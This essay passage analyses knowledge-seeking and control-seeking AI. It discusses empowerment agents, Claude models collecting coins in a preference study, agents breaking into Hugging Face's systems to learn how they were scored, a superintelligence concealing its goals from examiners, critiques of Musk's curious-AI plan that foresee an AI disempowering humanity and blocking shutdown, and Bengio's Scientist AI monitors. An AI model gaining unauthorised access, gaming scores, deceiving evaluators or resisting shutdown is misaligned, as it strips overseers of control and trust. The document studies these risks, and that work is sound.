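Grid worlds have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to animal experiments. We know exactly what the agent wants because the experimenter specifies its goal, so the experiment can only show how the agent pursues it. This can reveal mistakes in the theory, or differences between the ideal agent and one that has to approximate. But long plans take so much computation, even in tiny worlds, that a knowledge-seeker's behaviour in a grid is poor evidence of what it would do with a planet's resources, when it could make years-long plans to acquire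 telescopes and computers.

### Agents rewarded for control

Researchers have also built agents whose reward is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) finds that empowerment works as a goal for certain physical control problems without any other reward. The agent moves towards states in which it has the most influence over what happens next. A pole balanced on its end is one such state, because a light push can send it either way, whereas a pole lying on the floor hardly responds.

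An agent that seeks control works well when the programmer wants it to keep control, as in balancing a pole, but it won't lay the pole down when someone needs it on the floor.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) studies agents that alter their surroundings to gain empowerment, instead of only moving to a better place. In the grid with walls from earlier, an agent in the corner can reach three squares in one step, which gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment. If it could knock down one of the two walls, it could reach four squares and have 2 bits. So it has a reason to demolish the wall even if it never intends to go through the gap. This seems to me more worrying than the balanced pole result, because an agent with this motivation might destroy other people's property.

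*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) compares the two aims directly. One agent got a reward modelled on empowerment, and another got one modelled on information gain. The researchers found promising evidence that the empowerment reward also makes an agent explore.

This doesn't show that the two aims are the same. They differ most clearly when the agent already has a complete map, so an experiment that stops while the agent still has something to learn can easily fail to reveal the difference.

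### Language models and coins

The agents in these experiments sought control because researchers rewarded them for it. Finding a language model that gathers resources without being asked would be more informative. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, came across something like this while studying the preferences of three of Anthropic's Claude models.

They put each model in a simulated building with four rooms of letters. One room held letters on topics the model had said it liked, such as consciousness. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, it cost the model 20 coins to enter the favourite room and 2 to enter the critical one. In others, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the critical one. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

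| Model | Letters read when rooms charged: favourite / critical | Letters read when rooms paid: favourite / critical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Charging for entry didn't stop the models from visiting the favourite room, but it was a weak test of how much they wanted to. Each model started with 200 coins, and entering all four rooms four times would have taken only 168. After paying once, it could read as many letters as it liked. The coins also had no other use, so spending them meant giving up nothing. And a preference for letters about consciousness isn't necessarily a desire to learn.

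Payment had a bigger effect. Sonnet 3.7 kept walking in and out of the critical room, entering about once every ten seconds, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. In one session, Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 coins and stopped reading the letters in the room. Opus 4 exploited the payments in three of its ten sessions. In another, it decided to resist the temptation to accumulate coins and spent most of the remaining time in the hallway.

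Nobody had told the models what the coins were for or that they should collect them. The models may have done so for ordinary reasons, rather than because they want resources for their own sake. The instructions described a system of rewards, and a model that has learned to do what a prompt seems to call for may have taken collecting coins to be the task. Human writing is also full of games in which the player collects coins. And the models were often confused. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it had plenty, and both Sonnet models got stuck in loops even when there were no coins to collect.

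In a stronger experiment, researchers would tell the model that the coins were worthless and would disappear at the end, and would make it give up something it otherwise chose to have in order to get them. They could then let the model buy something with the coins. If it collected many more after that change, it would probably want them as a means. If it collected just as many when they were worthless, that would be better evidence of a final goal, provided it had understood the instructions.

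Tagliabue and Dung didn't threaten the models with shutdown, so their experiment can't show whether the models would try to preserve themselves. Tests that do threaten shutdown have a similar problem. If we tell an agent to finish a job and then try to switch it off halfway, it has a reason to resist whatever it ultimately wants, just as Omohundro's chess robot does. If we also tell it to allow the shutdown, the two instructions conflict, and an agent that resists may have misjudged which one matters more. Resistance would be stronger evidence of what the agent ultimately wants if it had finished its job and expected no other.

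### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skill. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how they were scored, rather than by stealing the answers.

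If METR is right, the agents gained unauthorised access to computers in order to learn how their test was scored. We would expect this from an agent that wants knowledge and treats power as a means. But this knowledge is also very useful to an agent that wants a high score, so acquiring it was probably a subgoal. The agents' final goal might have been the score, completing the task or something we wouldn't easily recognise, and they may not have had a stable final goal. To find out whether they valued this knowledge as an end, we would have to see whether they still pursued it when it could no longer affect their results.

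That experiment would be much harder to run on a superintelligence. The monkeys did not know what Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka were measuring, but an agent that investigates how its examiners score it may work out what they hope to see. If it wanted knowledge above everything else and expected them to restrict it if they found out, it could turn down one useless bit of information today in order to learn many more later. Its examiners would then record that it had no curiosity.

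## Proposals to build an AI that seeks truth

If examiners might never find out what goals a superintelligence has, the goals its designers try to give it matter a lot. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that designers should make it curious. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would rather build a system that has extensive knowledge but no goals.

### Musk's case for curiosity

In a live discussion on Twitter in July 2023, Musk said that his AI company, xAI, would try to understand the universe, and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He expected a superintelligence to preserve us because it would find humanity more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

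Astral Codex Ten quotes Musk's two reasons for preferring curiosity to a moral code. The first is that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. The second is that teaching an AI what is good also teaches it what is bad, so a small fault could turn it into the opposite of what its designers intended. Scott Alexander replies that there is little evidence of such reversals. His example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained very hard to be anti-Nazi and which became anti-Nazi. He adds that if goals did flip, a curious AI could become one that hates anything interesting and sterilises the Earth to make it as dull as the Moon. In answer to the first reason, he says that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone else.

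By November 2025, Musk wanted AI to have three values: truth, beauty and curiosity (interview transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). He put truth first because he thinks an AI that has to believe falsehoods will reason its way to terrible conclusions. He said beauty was hard to describe, and he didn't explain how it would protect anyone. It might help a little. A curious agent has less reason to keep something once it has studied it, while an agent that loves beauty may want to keep looking at it, although it could easily prefer glaciers to cities.

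Musk gave his fullest version of the argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI has to exist and be intelligent to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread and to last. It would also want humanity to continue, because it would be curious about where humanity will go. Musk doesn't expect people to control anything vastly more intelligent than they are, and he says his plan isn't certain to work.

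For the plan to work, all of the following have to be true:

- Developers can give an AI the goal of learning about the universe.
- The AI would learn more from people than from anything else it could do with the same resources.
- It would keep learning from them for as long as it existed.
- It would learn the most by leaving them alive and free.

### More interesting than what?

Musk usually compares people with rocks, but an AI that took over the Earth could do much more with it than turn it into another Mars. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) that an AI that wants as much as possible of something compares us with its best alternative, not a trivial one.

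Suppose the AI can learn 1 bit a year from a lifeless planet, 100 bits from the Earth as it is, and 500 bits from an Earth full of creatures it has bred to be surprising. Musk would be right that we are more interesting than rocks, but the AI would still replace us because it would learn more from those creatures.

Musk answers that the AI would only get more copies of the same robot, which would add very little. But as Mowshowitz says, an AI that cared about variety could make the robots different from each other. An agent does learn less from things it designed itself, which gives people one advantage over robots. The AI could remove much of that advantage by setting up random starting conditions on a thousand planets and watching what evolved.

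Yudkowsky and Soares object in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, that a superintelligence that valued truth more than anything else would kill us, because keeping people free, healthy and happy is an inefficient way to discover truths. This objection applies whether the AI would keep people to do research or to be studied. Musk said in the Singju Post interview that a larger human population would be more likely to understand the universe, which is plausible while people do the research. But he told Patel that AI may exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five or six years. After that, an AI could probably make more discoveries by using our land and energy for its own computers.

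The objection is strongest against an agent that values all truths equally. An agent with a special interest in people would need some people to exist. But it might want them to be free so that it could see what they chose, without caring whether they were happy. If it was interested in disease, it would want some of them to be ill.

Musk also treats understanding the universe and watching something interesting as the same goal. Mowshowitz points out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. As in Alexander's example of the emptied solar system, the danger comes from an agent that wants to be right rather than to learn. Musk's argument therefore works better for an AI that wants to learn than for one that wants to understand, although understanding is the goal in his mission statement for xAI.

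### Interest is not care

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as informative as human happiness. It might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer in order to compare them.

Patel put a similar point to Musk, saying that humans try to understand the universe but don't help chimpanzees expand their territory. Musk replied that we have set up protected zones for chimpanzees even though we could have exterminated them. But we protect chimpanzees largely because many people think they matter, and scientists who were merely curious about them have often kept them in cages.

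Alexander also expects the AI to lose interest. Researchers have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Suppose an AI learns 1,000 bits from its first century of watching us, and half as much in each century after that. It could never learn more than 2,000 bits from us. If it could learn 10 bits a century by using the Earth for something else, it would stop watching after seven centuries, because the eighth would yield only 7.8 bits. Human societies keep changing, so the yield might level off instead of falling toward zero. But we would then be safe only while the yield stayed above what the AI could learn from the next best use of the planet.

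Even while the AI was interested in people, it might not need them alive. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand of them, learn the basic principles, and then run simulations. The simulated people could be very crude, like the residents of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, and eventually use the Earth's atoms to build a particle accelerator.

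### The best defence

Musk's best argument is that eliminating humanity would gain the AI very few extra robots or solar cells, and would lose the information associated with us. He is right that the gain would be a tiny share of what a superintelligence could own, but the AI could still learn more from that gain than from us. Suppose it controls a billion planets and expects to learn 100 bits from the Earth's people that it can't learn anywhere else. If the matter in one more planet would let it learn 1,000 bits, it will take the Earth, even though this increases its holdings by only a billionth. If it already has so much matter that one more planet would let it learn only 1 bit, it will leave the Earth alone.

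This makes the early period the most dangerous, because the AI would have the least matter then and so would have the most use for ours. An impatient AI would also be more dangerous. One that could launch a few probes and wait for them to bring other planets under its control might never need to use the Earth.

The claim that we are irreplaceable is more convincing. A scan of a person contains only what the AI thought to record, and the AI can't know what it will want to ask in a million years. Its simulations might also contain mistakes that it could find only by comparing them with real people. Since it could never undo our extinction, a patient knowledge-seeker would have reason to delay it, just as KL-KSA puts off actions that might trap it. But a reason to wait doesn't rule out driving us extinct later, and the AI could make better scans in the meantime.

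An AI might also leave us alone to avoid spoiling its evidence. If it interfered constantly, it would learn how people respond to a superintelligence, not what they would have done without one. But experimenters learn what causes what by interfering, so the AI could leave some people undisturbed and experiment on the rest.

People might not be well off even if an AI left them undisturbed. An AI that wanted a natural record of human history would not cure our diseases or stop our wars, because that would change the history. Musk also hopes for an age of plenty, but creating one would disturb the record as much as a massacre would.

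The AI also would not need all of us. If it could learn 99% of what there is to know about humanity from a million people, keeping the other eight billion would teach it at most the remaining 1%, and it would weigh that gain against other uses of the planet.

So this defence gives a curious AI a reason not to exterminate us at the start, but much weaker reasons to keep us numerous, free or happy. The AI would also have a strong reason to take away our power to switch it off, because it can't learn anything once it is off. Musk accepts that we would lose control. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Rob Bensinger replies that calling for an international ban on developing superintelligence is a better option than hoping an AI will let us come along.

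### Whether anyone can make an AI curious

These proposals assume that developers can choose what the AI will want. Alexander thinks they can't, because they train an AI by rewarding and punishing its behaviour, and many different goals would produce the behaviour they reward. His example is an AI that is curious only about things that already exist. In training, it would explore ruins and distant moons, as its developers hoped. Later, it might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated.

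He says this problem is no worse for xAI than for anyone else, but he gives reasons why curiosity would be harder to get right than obedience. Developers can practise making AI obedient while it does office work, but it isn't clear how a maximally curious AI would be useful there. Goals that are close to curiosity but not quite right may also be unusually harmful, since some of them involve vivisection. And people with an obedient AI can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if that goes badly, whereas a curious AI would have no reason to obey an order to stop. This last argument is good, but an obedient superintelligence would also give enormous power to whoever gave the orders.

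Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's chatbot, Grok, as evidence that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Grok had attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on X. According to If Anyone Builds It, Grok had instructions at the time not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk. The company eventually had to tell it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said about controversial topics.

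Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Changing its instructions hadn't fixed this, and he thought the problem was in the underlying model. His solution was to train new versions on data without the material he believed had contaminated Grok's thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will work, because training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it robustly care about truth.

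Musk's explanation supports his critics, since a chatbot that says whatever the user wants to hear isn't seeking truth. Grok's posts also show that xAI couldn't predict what Grok would do with a short instruction about how to handle controversial claims. But they are weak evidence about whether an AI could be trained to be curious, because giving a chatbot such an instruction is very different from training an agent to explore.

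In 2026, Musk told Patel that developers would in future train AI against reality, because nobody can fool physics. He said that if an AI had false beliefs about rockets, its rocket would blow up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people. For example, it might design a working engine but mislead engineers who couldn't understand the design. This kind of training rewards an AI for knowing the truth, but not for telling people the truth or wanting to know more than the task requires.

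Patel also pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a system will do physics within it. That seems true, but it supports Patel's point that people who are very good at finding the truth can use it to serve almost any goal.

Musk also wants tools that trace an AI's mistakes and attempts at deception to their origin inside the model. These would be useful whatever goal developers chose, but his plan would need them more than most because small differences between kinds of curiosity lead to very different results. xAI's record on checking its models is not reassuring. Nolan (2025) reported that the company launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety reports. Mowshowitz reports that its former safety team has since left, and that Musk responded by saying safety was everyone's job.

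### A system that answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a system without goals, called Scientist AI, to avoid the problem of choosing a goal. They say an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. They want Scientist AI to have intelligence but no goals, and to affect the world only through the answers it gives.

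The system has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories about what caused the data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions. The world model gives each theory a weight:

weight of a theory = 2^−L × P(data, given the theory),

where L is the theory's length in bits. As in AIXI, shorter theories start with more weight. After scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, the inference machine answers a question by averaging over the theories:

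P(answer, given the question) = Σ weight × P(answer, given the question and the theory), summed over every theory.

Suppose somebody asks whether a new drug will cause harm, and there are two theories. One takes 10 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 0.1. The other takes 12 bits, so it starts with a quarter of the weight, but it gives the data a probability of 0.4. They end up with equal weight. If the shorter theory implies that the drug is harmless and the longer one implies a 60% chance of harm, Scientist AI answers 30%. Bengio and colleagues say that ordinary training often leads a system to put all its confidence in just one of several equally good explanations. Such a system might rely on the shorter theory here and report no risk.

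The system also has to separate what is true from what people say. If its data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it should treat this as evidence that somebody wrote it. The sentence's truth is one possible cause of their writing it, and their motives are another. A language model that only predicts text does not have this separation built in.

Exact answers usually take too much computation. It may be easy to calculate the chance that the grass is wet if it is raining, but to calculate the chance that it is raining if the grass is wet, the system has to consider snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause, in every combination. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a neural network to approximate the answer by practicing on imaginary examples from the world model. They compare this to the board game Go. Its rules fit on a page of code, but a program has to play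 a huge number of games to learn to play well.

### Keeping goals out

Scientist AI would have a lot of knowledge without having knowledge as a goal. It learns from data that people give it, and training changes only its internal parameters, whereas KL-KSA chooses its actions to gain information. If the design works, Scientist AI would have no reason to protect itself or gather resources, because it would have no goals.

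But a system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the system came to pursue long-run accuracy in its predictions, it might try to make the world more predictable. It would then pose the same dangers as Musk's plan, even though nobody had meant to build an agent.

Predictions can also come true because somebody made them. Suppose that customers panic if the system announces a 90% chance that their bank will fail, and that banks in this position then fail 90% of the time. If it announces a 5% chance, customers stay calm, and such banks fail 5% of the time. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system with a hidden goal could choose whichever one served that goal.

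Bengio and colleagues would prevent this by asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This question has only one correct answer, so the system has no choice to make. However, the answer may be wrong for a world in which people do see it. The situation described in the question must also be consistent with the data. If the system assigns that situation zero probability, every probability is an equally valid answer, and the system can again choose among them.

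As another safeguard, the system would keep no memory from one question to the next, so the same question would always get the same answer. A second copy could estimate the risk that revealing an answer would do harm, and withhold the answer if that risk was too high. Bengio and colleagues expect these measures to keep goals from emerging, but they say this threat needs more research.

A user could still supply a goal by asking the system what an agent would do to achieve it, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened, and asking again. Together, the user and the system would then behave like an agent pursuing the user's goal. Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the system refuse dangerous requests, but they say that technical measures can't solve this problem without laws and treaties.

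### The need for more data and computation

Bengio and colleagues claim that their system would become safer with more computing power, because its answers would approach the correct probabilities. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and in practice the system might never find an important theory. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit theories, and each extra bit doubles the number. In the drug example, if the system had missed the longer theory, it would have reported no risk instead of 30%.

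One proposal is to give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least won't miss those. The system would also estimate its own errors and set stricter limits when it was unsure. This should help with theories it has found but got slightly wrong, though less with a theory that neither people nor the system have thought of.

When Bengio and colleagues published the proposal in February 2025, researchers had used these methods only on theories in narrow fields, with neural networks much smaller than the leading AI models. The proposal therefore also includes a short-term plan to adapt an existing model to estimate the risk of an AI agent's proposed actions and block any that are too dangerous. The adapted model could be ready sooner than a system trained from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues expect it to offer weaker guarantees.

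Better answers would still take more computation, and more data where the evidence was thin. An agent that wanted better answers would have a reason to acquire both. Scientist AI would have no such reason if it really had no goals, but its users would. Bengio and colleagues say a system guarding an AI agent must be at least as capable as the agent. So if companies keep giving their agents more computing power, the systems guarding them will need more too.

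Developers would also face pressure to let the system collect its own data. An agent that can run its own experiments will probably learn faster than a system that has to wait for people to run them. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help design experiments without becoming an agent. For example, it could calculate which of several telescopes would reduce its uncertainty most, but people would decide whether the answer was worth the price.
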